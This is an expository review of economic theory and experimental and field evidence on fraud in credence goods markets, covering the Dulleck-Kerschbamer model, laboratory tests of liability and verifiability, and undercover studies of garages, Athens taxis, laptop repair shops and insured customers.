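# Experimental and field evidence on fraud in credence goods markets

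## How sellers of credence goods can cheat, and what theory predicts

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one they needed. Common examples are car repairs, medical treatment, legal advice and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city. In each case, the seller works out what the customer needs and then earns money by providing it. These markets are large. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, put car repairs in the European Union alone at about 100 billion euros a year.

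The term "credence good" comes from Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. They added it to Phillip Nelson's classification of search and experience goods. A customer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. The customer cannot judge a credence good even after using it. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of brake shoes. A new set works equally well whether or not the old set was worn out, so a driver who paid for a needless replacement never notices. A bad outcome can also be hard to interpret. A tooth that starts to ache a month after a check-up may have been healthy on the day, so the ache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

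Some economists also use the term "credence goods" for products like organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where customers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. The experiments on fraud mostly concern goods and services where customers do not know what they need.

### Three ways to cheat on a car repair

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a leaking cooler to distinguish three kinds of fraud. Sometimes a new gasket will fix the leak, and sometimes the whole cooler has to be replaced. Only the mechanic can find out which repair the car needs.

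In undertreatment, the mechanic replaces only the gasket although the car needs a new cooler, so it leaks again after a few days. In overtreatment, the mechanic installs a new cooler although a new gasket would have been enough. In overcharging, the mechanic replaces the gasket, which is all the car needs, but bills the owner for a new cooler.

The three kinds of fraud waste different amounts. Undertreatment wastes the whole cost of the repair, since the owner still has a broken car. Overtreatment wastes the difference in cost between a cooler and a gasket. Overcharging wastes nothing at first, because it only moves money from the customer to the seller. It does harm later if people who fear being overcharged put off repairs or stop going to garages.

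The types of cheating also differ in what the owner can detect. The car works afterwards in three of the four combinations of repair needed and repair done. It fails only after undertreatment, so the owner can detect that, but only in a model where a sufficient repair never fails. An owner whose car works cannot tell a proper repair from an excessive one or, without looking under the bonnet, know whether the new cooler on the bill was installed.

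### The market model

By the early 2000s economists had written a fair number of models of such markets, and the results contradicted one another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, traced most of the contradictions to differing assumptions and built one simple model that reproduces the main results. Nearly all the later experiments use some version of it. The customer has either a minor or a major problem, and the seller offers a small and a large service. The large service solves both problems, while the small one solves only the minor problem. Events then run in this order:

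1. The seller posts two prices, one for each service.
2. The customer sees the prices, knows only the odds of having a major problem, and either enters or leaves.
3. If the customer enters, the seller learns which problem the customer has.
4. The seller provides one of the two services.
5. The seller charges one of the two posted prices.

The seller earns the price charged minus the cost of the service provided. The customer earns the value of having the problem solved minus the price, or loses the price if the problem remains. If the customer leaves without buying, each side gets a payoff called its outside option.

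Two rules can limit the seller's choices. Liability requires the seller to solve the customer's problem, so the seller cannot provide the small service for a major problem at step 4. This rules out undertreatment. Verifiability means that the customer can see which service the seller provided, for example by asking a mechanic for the old part. The seller then has to charge the matching price at step 5, which rules out overcharging, but the customer still cannot tell from this whether the service was needed.

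### Working out the predictions

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this model in a large laboratory experiment with the following values. The customer has a major problem with probability 0.5 and gains 10 points if the problem is solved. The small service costs the seller 2 points and the large one 6. Prices must be whole numbers from 1 to 11. If the two sides don't trade, each gets an outside option of 1.6 points.

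If the seller always provides the right service, the customer always gets 10 points and the average cost is 4, which leaves 6 points for the two of them to divide. If they don't trade, they have 3.2 points between them. If the seller always provides the small service, the problem is solved half the time, so the average value is 5, the cost is 2, and 3 points remain. Constant undertreatment therefore leaves the pair slightly worse off than not trading.

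The predictions are based on the standard economic assumptions that buyers and sellers care only about their own money, are indifferent to risk, and can predict each other's choices.

In a market with neither rule, once the customer has entered, the seller earns most by providing the small service and charging the high price, whatever the problem is. The customer foresees this and expects a payoff of 5 (half of 10) minus the high price. That is 2 at a high price of 3, which is more than the outside option of 1.6, but only 1 at a high price of 4, so the customer enters only if the high price is at most 3. But at 3 even a cheating seller earns just 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out. No price suits both sides, so no trade takes place.

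The collapse depends on the payoffs, which Dulleck and colleagues chose to produce it because it gives the sharpest contrast with the other conditions. If a solved problem were worth 12 instead of 10, a price of 4 would leave each side with 2 points. The market would survive, but every customer would get the small service, and major problems would go unsolved. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show more generally that, without either rule, the market fails only when customers value the cure too little, and otherwise still serves them badly.

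With liability alone, the seller must solve a major problem. For a minor one, the seller provides the small service, because the large one would cost 4 points more and the seller can charge the high price either way. The customer therefore always gets the right service and always pays the high price, so in effect the market has one price. Knowing this, the customer enters as long as 10 minus the high price is at least 1.6, which allows a price of up to 8. The seller posts 8, pays 4 on average, and keeps 4, which leaves the customer with 2. Trade is fully efficient, but if the seller has posted a lower price for the small service, customers with minor problems are always overcharged.

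With verifiability alone, the seller must charge for the service actually provided, and so provides whichever one is more profitable. The large service costs the seller 4 more than the small one. If the prices differ by more than 4, every customer gets the large service, and if they differ by less, every customer gets the small one. The seller earns the same profit on both only when the prices differ by exactly 4. Economists call these equal-markup prices, and they leave the seller no reason to cheat in either direction.

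Customers can infer all this from the posted prices, so they will pay more when those prices lead to honest service. If the prices lead to undertreatment, customers will pay at most 3 for the small service, and the seller earns 1. If the prices lead to overtreatment, customers will pay at most 8 for the large service, and the seller earns 2. With equal markups, they will pay up to 10 for the large service. The seller therefore charges 6 for the small service and 10 for the large one, earning 4 on either, while the customer pays 8 on average and keeps a surplus of 2.

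| Rule in force | Prices the seller posts | Service the customer gets | Seller's average profit | Customer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None that both sides accept | None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Liability | High price of 8, low price irrelevant | The right one | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability | 6 and 10 | The right one | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8 | The right one | 4 | 2 |

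In theory, either rule prevents cheating completely, so it makes no difference which one a market has. Dulleck and colleagues call the two "equally effective" and test that claim in their experiment.

Liability and verifiability rely on different assumptions about behavior. Under liability, a self-interested seller provides the right service because it is the cheapest one allowed. Under verifiability, a seller with equal markups is indifferent between the services, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer have to assume that an indifferent seller provides the right one and that everybody knows this. The customer also has to work out the seller's incentives from the price list. If a seller posts prices of 6 and 9 instead of 6 and 10, the small service earns 4 and the large one 3, so a self-interested seller always provides the small one. The customer's expected result then drops from a gain of 2 to a loss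 of 1, even though the prices look better. To recognize this, the customer must know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves describe as "obviously a very strong assumption".

Their result also requires customers to be alike in what they need and what they would pay, and to stay with the seller once they have a diagnosis. If second opinions are cheap and only liability holds, the uniform price may not last, because a rival can specialise in small jobs and undercut it. Both rules are also imperfect in practice. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason or because the owner neglected it, so nobody can enforce liability perfectly. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that verifiability can fail too, because the worn part a mechanic hands over may have come from someone else's car.

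Still, some real price lists roughly match the theory's predictions. Many garages set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate, which comes close to an equal markup. Both rules more or less hold for taxis, since the meter records the trip and the passenger pays on arrival. The remaining way to cheat is to take a detour, which is a form of overtreatment. A fixed starting fee weakens the motive for detours by making many short trips more attractive than a few long ones.

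### Telling fraud from error

Some studies look for needless work in actual repairs and operations. A survey by the US Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Emons reports that ordinary patients in the Swiss canton of Ticino had 33 per cent more of the seven most important operations than doctors and their families did. Lawyers' families had about as few as doctors' families.

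Figures like these fit the theory, but they rarely show why a seller provided the wrong service. A mechanic who replaces a sound cooler may be cheating, may be unsure whether a gasket would hold and prefer to be safe, or may have misdiagnosed the problem. The bill is the same in all three cases. The model excludes the last two because its seller always knows the problem, so every wrong service is a choice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside differences in skill and effort as problems less specific to credence goods, but these differences still exist in real garages. In *Car mechanics in the lab* (Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2014), professional mechanics played the seller in an experimental market and were more inclined than other participants to provide larger services than customers needed. One possible reason is habit from their training, in which case at least some needless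 repairs would not be fraud.

A second weakness of ordinary data is that they seldom contain a case where only one thing changed. Garages that offer guarantees may also have better mechanics and richer customers, and any of the three could explain a lower rate of needless repairs at those garages.

A laboratory experiment deals with both difficulties by creating the market from scratch. The seller sees on the computer exactly which problem the customer has, so misdiagnosis is impossible. The researchers set the costs and can add liability or verifiability without changing anything else. But the setting is less realistic, because the sellers are usually students playing for a few euros, with no professional pride or employer to influence their behavior.

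Natural field experiments restore realism by studying real sellers at work without their knowledge. The researchers send in customers whose needs they already know. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, for instance, Schneider (2012) paid undercover visits to garages with a test vehicle. Knowing the right repair lets researchers identify needless ones but does not by itself reveal the seller's motive, so the better designs also vary what the seller believes about the customer. In a study of taxis in Athens that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, three passengers took the same trip at nearly the same time, one posing as a local, one as a Greek from out of town and one as a foreigner. The passenger's language does not affect a driver's ability to find the way, so incompetence is a poor explanation if foreigners systematically get longer routes or higher bills than locals. Researchers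 in the field can seldom change the rules of the market itself, for example by imposing liability on half the garages in a city, so evidence on the effects of such changes has to come mainly from the laboratory.

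## Liability, verifiability, reputation and competition in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested how market rules change sellers' behavior by having 936 undergraduates trade in the market described above. They ran all 16 combinations of four features, each either present or absent: liability, verifiability, reputation (whether customers could recognize sellers they had met before), and competition (whether customers could choose among several sellers).

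Participants played on computers in groups of eight, four as sellers and four as customers, and kept their roles for 16 rounds. In the simplest markets, the software paired sellers and customers at random each round without showing customers which seller they had. After each round, customers learned their earnings, which revealed the price charged and whether the service had solved the problem. They were not told which service they had needed. Participants earned 14 euros on average for about an hour and a half.

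The researchers measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that participants realized. If every customer trades and gets the right service, participants average 3 points per round, compared with 1.6 if they don't trade. Trade can add at most 1.4 points per person, so efficiency is the average profit minus 1.6, divided by 1.4. With liability alone, for example, sellers earned 3.44 points per round and customers 2.12. The average is 2.78, so efficiency was (2.78 − 1.6) / 1.4 = 0.84.

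The table shows the four markets without reputation or competition. Undertreatment is the share of customers with a major problem who got the small service. Overcharging is the share of customers who needed and got the small service but paid the higher price.

| Rule in force | Trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0.18 | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 0.84 | Impossible | 75% |
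| Verifiability | 50% | 0.16 | 60% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 0.81 | Impossible | Impossible |

### Trade without rules

Customers entered the market with neither liability nor verifiability 45 per cent of the time, although theory predicted no trade there. Sellers undertreated only about half of the customers who had a major problem. About a quarter of the sellers provided the right service in every round, while roughly three in ten always provided the small service and charged the high price.

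Sellers who always provided the right service did so for only a few customers. At that rate of trade, a typical seller served about seven customers in the whole experiment, and only three or four of them had a major problem. Some of the sellers who never undertreated anyone must also have overcharged, since sellers overcharged in 88 per cent of the possible cases.

Customers earned 1.00 point per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. They learned this slowly because a customer with a minor problem cannot be undertreated. Customers traded again 57 per cent of the time after a round in which the service solved their problem, but only 32 per cent of the time after undertreatment. Trade declined steadily over the 16 rounds, so a longer experiment might have come closer to the predicted collapse.

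Efficiency was much lower than the volume of trade because undertreatment cancelled most of the gains from correct treatment. Together, the two sides earned 3.2 points if they did not trade, 4 if a major problem was treated correctly and 8 if a minor one was, but they lost 2 points in each case of undertreatment.

### Liability

Liability raised trade from 45 to 82 per cent and efficiency from 0.18 to 0.84. Most of the remaining loss came from customers who stayed out of the market, since nearly everyone who entered it got the right service. Trade also held steady over the 16 rounds instead of declining.

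With this protection, the average price customers paid rose from 7.08 to 7.77 points, and in more than 80 per cent of trades the large service was priced at exactly 8, as theory predicts. Even so, customers' profit more than doubled, from 1.00 to 2.12.

Sellers still overcharged in 75 per cent of the possible cases, but this cost customers little because sellers usually set the two prices close together, most commonly at 6 and 8 or 7 and 8. A false bill therefore added only one or two points. Adding verifiability to liability made overcharging impossible and left trade and efficiency almost unchanged.

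In the experiment, however, liability was perfect because the software did not let the seller choose the small service when a customer had a major problem. A legal liability rule works after the fact, and somebody has to prove that the service failed. Dulleck and colleagues point out that this can be impossible in medicine, because a court can hardly measure whether the pain has gone, even though the patient knows. Real sellers may also be unsure what the customer needs. If they have to answer for failures, the large service is the safer choice, so liability can encourage overtreatment. The figure of 0.84 therefore shows what liability achieves when enforcement is certain and free and diagnosis is perfect, and an actual court would probably achieve less.

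### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability left trade at 50 per cent and efficiency at 0.16, no better than having no rule, although theory predicted it would work as well as liability. That prediction depended on sellers posting equal-markup prices. In the working-paper version of the study, Dulleck and colleagues report that only 29 of the 704 price pairs sellers posted, about 4 per cent, had equal markups. In 94 per cent of cases the small service was more profitable.

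The most popular prices were 6 and 8, which sellers posted 38 per cent of the time. These prices look fair because, if the seller is honest, each side earns 4 points when the problem is minor and 2 when it is major. But the small service earns the seller 2 points more than the large one. As with the prices of 6 and 9 discussed earlier, a customer who understood this would expect to lose a point on average and would stay out, but many customers entered.

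The rarity of equal markups cannot be the whole explanation, because even at those prices, where theory predicts honest service, sellers overtreated 40 per cent of customers with a minor problem. The most common equal-markup prices, 4 and 8, show what can go wrong. Suppose the customer has a minor problem:

- With the small service, the seller earns 4 − 2 = 2 and the customer gains 10 − 4 = 6.
- With the large service, the seller earns 8 − 6 = 2 and the customer gains 10 − 8 = 2.

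The standard theory leaves out two motives that can affect which service a seller provides. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer overtreats, because this cuts the customer's gain from 6 to 2 at no cost to the seller, while one who cares about the total gain provides the small service.

A dislike of inequality could explain why sellers avoided the predicted prices of 6 and 10, but not why those prices would have failed if sellers had posted them. At those prices, correct treatment of a major problem leaves the seller with 4 points and the customer with none. When the problem is minor, the small service gives each of them 4 points, so a seller who dislikes inequality has no reason to overtreat.

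Social preferences may also explain why liability did so much better. In a market with neither rule, theory already predicts the worst possible behavior, so sellers who care about customers can only improve on it. With verifiability and equal markups, theory predicts perfect behavior, so sellers who resent a customer's larger gain can only make things worse. Such sellers have little opportunity to do so under liability, because they cannot undertreat, and overtreating costs them 4 points without hurting the customer, whom they could charge the high price anyway.

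In the working paper, Dulleck and colleagues first tried a simpler account, in which some sellers feel bad about cheating. It explained why the market with neither liability nor verifiability did better than predicted, but not why the market with verifiability did worse. The worse result only makes sense if some sellers are willing to harm customers when it costs them nothing.

The evidence for overtreatment at prices of 4 and 8 was thin, because sellers had posted that pair only 17 times. They overtreated three of the eight customers with a minor problem who traded at those prices. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, therefore ran the verifiability market again with 128 new participants and with prices set by software. The large service always cost 8, which gave both sides 2 points, while the price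 of the small service varied. The table shows sellers' behavior in the last ten rounds. Where it gives two figures, they come from two versions of the experiment, one of which left out the prices 3 and 8.

| Prices | Seller's profit on small and large service | Undertreatment | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 10%, 24% | 33%, 53% |
| 5 and 8 | 3 and 2 | 74%, 78% | 0%, 10% |
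| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | 88%, 77% | 8%, 0% |
| 7 and 8 | 5 and 2 | 82%, 64% | 0%, 0% |

The new data confirm that equal markups do not make sellers reliable. Most sellers also responded strongly to money. When the small service became one point more profitable than the large one, the undertreatment rate jumped to about three quarters and overtreatment almost disappeared, so few sellers would give up even one point to reduce the earnings of a customer who was earning more than they were.

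Kerschbamer and colleagues then classified 53 of the 64 sellers by their choices across the different prices. Only 13 behaved as the standard theory assumes, choosing the more profitable service and, when both were equally profitable, the right one for the customer. Another 13 provided the right service even when it reduced their profit, and 10 gave up money to reduce inequality. The other 17 put their own profit first but did not reliably help the customer when both services were equally profitable. No seller consistently gave up money to make customers worse off regardless of who was earning more.

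This variety supports the social-preference explanation, but because software set the prices, the test could not show why sellers in the original experiment chose 6 and 8. Customers' reactions may also matter, because liability removes the one kind of fraud they notice and so may keep them in the market even if sellers cheat in other ways.

### Reputation and competition

In the markets with reputation, each seller had a fixed identification number, and customers could look up the prices and profits from their own past dealings with that seller. They could refuse to trade but could not choose another seller. When neither liability nor verifiability applied, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 per cent. Sellers' profits rose from 2.69 to 3.21, while customers still earned less than their outside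 option.

Sellers may have improved their billing rather than their service because honest billing cost them less and was easier for customers to notice. Charging the lower price cost a seller about 2.5 points on average, and the customer saw it at once. Treating a major problem properly cost 4 points more than undertreating it.

Customers also had little information about each seller. With four sellers and 16 rounds, they met each seller about four times, and only about two of those meetings involved a major problem. They could not see how a seller had treated anyone else. Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether shared records would have worked better, but they cite experiments on experience goods by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which reputation had a large effect whether buyers saw only their own history or everyone's. Buyers in those markets always discovered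 bad quality, so the weak effect of reputation in the credence goods market may have more to do with hidden cheating than with private records.

Under competition, customers could see all four price lists and pick any seller, and a seller could serve several customers at once. Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade under every combination of rules. With neither liability nor verifiability, trade rose to 73 per cent, but efficiency was only 0.13. Sellers in that market undertreated 73 per cent of customers with a major problem, so the customer and seller together earned about 3.7 points from an average trade, only slightly more than the 3.2 from not trading.

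The next table gives efficiency for all 16 markets.

| Rule in force | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Verifiability | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Liability and verifiability | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Smaller differences in this table may be due to chance. Members of a group influence one another, so each group of eight counts as a single observation, and every market with reputation or competition had only six groups. For example, the rise in efficiency from 0.18 to 0.27 with reputation is not statistically significant. Neither is the increase in undertreatment from 53 to 73 per cent with competition.

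Under liability, competition mainly shifted the gains to customers. Their profit rose from 2.12 to 4.56 points, while sellers undercut one another so much that they earned 1.23 points, less than they would have made by staying out of the market.

Competition did little for efficiency except under verifiability, where it raised efficiency from 0.16 to 0.34, or to 0.46 when combined with reputation. One likely reason is that competition moved prices closer to the predicted equal markups. With competition alone, the share of price pairs with equal markups rose from 4 to 23 per cent, and the most common pair was 3 and 7. With both competition and reputation, undertreatment was 36 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under verifiability alone, but overtreatment rose from 5 to 19 per cent. Efficiency was still only a little over half the level reached with liability alone.

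### Car mechanics as sellers

To check whether professionals behave differently from students, Beck and colleagues ran the game with 96 car mechanics as sellers and students as customers. The mechanics were third- or fourth-year apprentices who worked in garages while attending a vocational school in Innsbruck. The researchers compared them with the 140 student sellers from the original markets with no rule, with liability alone and with verifiability alone.

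Liability and verifiability had broadly the same effects on mechanics as on students. With mechanics as sellers, liability raised efficiency from 0.11 to 0.62, while verifiability raised it only to 0.13. With neither rule, mechanics undertreated 61 per cent of customers with a major problem, compared with 53 per cent for students, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The mechanics differed from the students in how often they overtreated. They provided the large service for 20 per cent of minor problems with no rule, 11 per cent with liability and 25 per cent with verifiability, compared with 6, 2 and 5 per cent among students. Greed cannot explain this in the markets without verifiability, where a mechanic could have provided the small service, charged the same high price and kept 4 more points. Beck and colleagues suspect a habit from garage work, where a failed repair causes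 trouble and an excessive one usually goes unnoticed. The mechanics overtreated less in later rounds, which is consistent with a habit that weakens as they gain experience with the game.

Liability also achieved less with mechanics (0.62) than with students (0.84), mostly because fewer customers traded (67 per cent compared with 82 per cent). Beck and colleagues think overtreatment may have driven customers away, but under liability alone customers could not see which service they had received. They did know that the sellers were mechanics, and that alone may have made them wary.

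Given these results, the low rate of overtreatment among students is a poor guide to real garages. The game also left out misdiagnosis, and its sellers set their own prices and rarely made the large service the more profitable one. In medicine, where diagnoses are uncertain and someone other than the doctor often sets the fees, Dulleck and colleagues expect overtreatment to be a bigger problem than in their experiment.

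## What real sellers respond to: repeat custom, customers' knowledge and insurance

### Repeat custom

A mechanic who expects a customer to come back has more to lose by cheating. To test whether this makes garages more honest, Schneider used a car with three prepared defects: a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail light. On some visits the driver posed as a one-time customer who was moving away, with moving boxes visible in the back of the car. On others the driver gave an address near the garage and mentioned looking for a regular mechanic. Each time the driver asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price.

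In their survey, Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics missed at least one of the defects in about 80 per cent of the 91 visits, and that about 30 per cent of visits involved unnecessary repairs. The prospect of repeat custom made no significant difference to the diagnosis, the recommended repairs or the repair price. Only the diagnosis fee differed, at 37.70 dollars for the supposed regular and 59.75 dollars for the customer who was leaving town. In the laboratory, too, reputation improved sellers' billing more than their service.

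Much of the bad service in Schneider's visits to 40 garages may not have been fraud, since a garage that overlooks low coolant passes up work it could have billed. *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a Managerial Econ blog post about the visits, reports that only 27 garages found the loose cable, although the driver had mentioned that the car sometimes failed to start. Eleven noticed the low coolant, and ten recommended costly and plainly unnecessary work such as a new starter motor.

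Schneider acknowledged that incompetence could have played a part. Garages with free capacity at the time of the visit were more likely to recommend a repair, possibly because they wanted the income, but a mechanic with time to spare may also inspect a car more closely. With only 91 visits, the study could have missed a modest benefit of repeat custom, especially if mechanics doubted a stranger's promise to return.

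Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, studied repeat custom and competition together, using checks of garages by the German automobile club ADAC. The club recorded overcharging when a garage billed for more repairs than the faults it had fixed. Rasch and Waibel added data on each garage's distance from the motorway, its number of rivals within ten kilometres and its finances.

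Overcharging was less common where a garage had more rivals nearby. It was more common among garages in financial trouble and among those close to a motorway exit, which presumably get more customers who are only passing through. Rasch and Waibel suggest that competition reduces overcharging because nearby rivals make it easier to get a second opinion, so a garage that inflates its diagnosis is more likely to lose the job. Customers in the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues could not go elsewhere after a diagnosis, because once they had entered the market they had to accept whatever the seller did.

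However, only six of the 124 garages overcharged, so one or two different results could have changed these patterns. The number of rivals each garage faced was also not random, and places with many garages differ from places with few in other ways. The club's measure also misses garages that bill for the right repairs but exaggerate the hours.

### What the driver thinks the passenger knows

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) studied taxis in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* partly because it is hard to tell fraud from incompetence in garages. A taxi driver has no diagnosis to get wrong, and an unnecessary detour has no value to the passenger. Drivers in Athens also keep everything they earn beyond a fixed cost, so they gain directly from cheating. Because the city has so many taxis, they often wait a long time for the next passenger, which makes a detour more attractive than finishing the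 ride quickly.

In the taxi study mentioned earlier, three passengers took each route at nearly the same time. The "local" only named the destination, in Greek. The Greek from out of town also asked whether the driver knew the address and mentioned being unfamiliar with the city, and the foreigner said the same in English. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver would expect a Greek from out of town to know the tariff but not the streets, and a foreigner to know neither. Comparing the two Greek speakers therefore shows the effect of not knowing the route, and comparing the out-of-town Greek with the foreigner shows the effect of not knowing the tariff.

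Each passenger carried a hidden GPS logger, which let the researchers separate the two kinds of fraud. They measured detours by comparing a ride with the shortest of the three. To detect overcharging, they calculated the correct fare for the route the driver had actually taken and compared it with the bill. In 2010 the daytime fare was 1.16 euros plus 0.66 euros per kilometre, with a charge per minute instead whenever the taxi was moving very slowly. A ride of 13 kilometres in flowing traffic should therefore have cost 9.74 euros, and the two kinds of fraud would show up as follows:

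- If the driver adds a detour of one kilometre, the meter correctly shows 10.40 euros. The bill matches the route, and only the distance reveals the fraud.
- If the driver goes straight there but applies the night rate of 1.16 euros per kilometre, the distance is right and the bill comes to 16.24 euros.

The method understates detours if all three drivers take one, since the shortest ride is then too long as well.

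*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) covered 348 rides on 16 routes. Drivers took strangers, both Greek-speaking and foreign, on significantly longer detours than locals. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas), strangers' detours were about twice as long as locals'. The two groups of strangers did not differ significantly, as one would expect if only knowledge of the route matters for detours. Overcharging on the bill, by contrast, was more common for foreigners (23 per cent) than for Greek speakers (6 per cent).

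Overcharging also cost passengers more than detours did. When drivers overcharged, they added about 3 euros, or roughly a quarter of the fare, while detours added less than 1 euro on average. Still, more than three quarters of the foreigners paid the correct fare for the route, although they would almost certainly never meet the driver again.

Incompetence cannot easily explain these differences, but prejudice is harder to rule out. Kerschbamer and Sutter concede that drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners, regardless of what they thought foreigners knew about fares. This objection does not apply to the detours, since drivers also took longer routes with Greeks from out of town.

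The researchers also varied how rich the passengers seemed. Some wore a suit, carried a briefcase and, on trips to a hotel, asked for an expensive one. Others wore casual clothes, carried a backpack and asked for a cheap hostel in the same street. The 2011 working paper, based on 174 rides, reported that passengers who looked rich got longer detours and slightly more false bills. The published study, with twice as many rides, found no effect of perceived income on fraud.

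### A little knowledge about computers

If drivers cheat strangers because strangers know less, customers might protect themselves by looking up their problem before going to a seller. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested this in five German cities in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so that the laptops produced only a black screen and a series of beeps. A repair shop only had to open the case and push the modules back in.

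Websites that interpret such beeps suggested a problem with either the memory modules or the main board, so a customer who looked up the beeps could easily reach the wrong answer. The researchers emailed each of 119 shops one of five messages, chosen at random, and then sent someone who did not know which message the shop had received to drop off the laptop.

| What the email said about the repair | Average price in euros |
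|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | 38.21 |
| The memory modules may be the problem (correct) | 44.85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than 50 euros | 47.09 |
| The main board may be the problem (wrong) | 84.50 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than 200 euros | 86.86 |

The correct guess did not lower the price. The small increases with the correct guess and the 50-euro limit could easily be due to chance, and about a third of the shops given that limit exceeded it. The wrong guess and the 200-euro limit raised prices significantly. One shop's bill of 450 euros raised the average for the wrong guess, but without it the average was still 67.10 euros.

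An honest shop might need longer if a customer's wrong guess sends it looking in the wrong place. To check this, Kerschbamer and colleagues later surveyed 30 repair shops. Twenty-eight called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 thought a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the job. The bills are also evidence against this explanation, because shops claimed services unrelated to the fault in 10 of 46 cases after a wrong guess or a high price limit, compared with 5 of 71 cases otherwise.

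Knowledge protected passengers in Athens because a driver could assume that a local would notice a detour. It did not protect these customers in the same way. A customer who suspected the memory modules might still not know whether they needed replacing or only pushing back in, so even a correct guess left room for a needless repair. A wrong guess was worse because it showed the shop that the customer could not recognize the fault and might accept an explanation that justified an expensive repair. Since customers cannot tell whether their guesses are right, Kerschbamer and colleagues advise them to keep them to themselves.

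That advice may not apply to every repair. The fault was cheap to fix, and shops charged little for it when customers offered no guess, so a correct diagnosis could save customers less than it might with an expensive fault. Each message also went to only about 24 shops, too few to detect a small discount.

Telling a seller about a second opinion has not worked much better. In an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues (2020), which Kerschbamer and colleagues describe, an undercover patient told dentists that other dentists online would also look at the X-ray. Needless treatment fell only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. Bindra and colleagues (2021) found that computer shops in Germany charged no less when customers said they had already been to another shop.

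### Choosing a seller by online ratings

Customers can also use the internet to choose a seller rather than to diagnose the problem. In theory, ratings should be a poor guide to sellers of credence goods, because customers cannot tell whether they were cheated. In a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues (2016), making every seller's record public did not significantly reduce undertreatment compared with letting customers see only their own past dealings.

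After the first round of laptop repairs, Kerschbamer and colleagues noticed that shops with more bad ratings had charged more. They then tested this in a new city, Berlin, with the same fault and a prediction made in advance. All 58 shops in the test had at least three reviews and repaired the laptop. Shops rated below the median charged 59.52 euros on average, while those rated above it charged 43.48 euros.

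Two assistants coded thousands of the reviews and found that the number of stars depended mainly on whether the staff were friendly and whether the repair had worked. Ratings can still reflect fraud that customers do not see, because shops that did well on these visible qualities also tended to charge less for the same repair. In the first round, badly rated shops raised their prices the most when the customer guessed wrong or set the high limit, which looks more like exploiting ignorance than like charging high prices in general.

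The review platform Yelp uses software to pick out reviews it considers reliable, and it recommended only 23 per cent of those for the Berlin shops. Shops with good recommended reviews tended to charge less for repairs, but shops with good reviews that Yelp did not recommend tended to charge more, perhaps because some dishonest shops write or commission their own reviews.

The evidence on ratings is weaker than the evidence on guesses because the researchers could not assign ratings to shops at random, and low prices may themselves earn a shop good reviews. The difference between better and worse rated shops in Berlin also only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a test that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction.

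### When someone else pays

Insured customers have less reason to keep a bill down, which economists call moral hazard. A seller who expects this may provide more than the customer needs or overcharge. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, named this reaction "second-degree moral hazard". It can occur even if the customer does nothing, as long as the seller thinks the customer will not mind a higher bill.

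Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested the effect of insurance in 2016 by taking computers with one faulty memory module to 61 repair shops, about a quarter of those in Austria. The fault produced a clear error message, so any competent shop could identify it. At some shops the customer just asked for a bill, and at the others the customer asked for a bill for the insurance. The average price was 70 euros when the customer didn't mention insurance and 129 euros when they did, an increase of more than 80 per cent.

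The university's computer department then inspected the machines and compared the work with the bills. Overtreatment, such as fitting unnecessary new parts, occurred only when the customer mentioned insurance and accounted for about a third of the increase, some 20 euros. The other two thirds, about 40 euros, came from shops billing insured customers for an extra half hour of work on average.

The inspectors could see which parts a shop had replaced, but nobody had timed the mechanics, so some shops may have spent longer testing the insured computers. Kerschbamer and Sutter consider this unlikely because the repair takes 10 to 15 minutes and most shops charge by the half hour. A mechanic could run further tests and still finish within the first half hour. When the researchers asked 15 shops why insured customers paid more, most chose the explanation that these customers care less about costs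 because someone else is paying.

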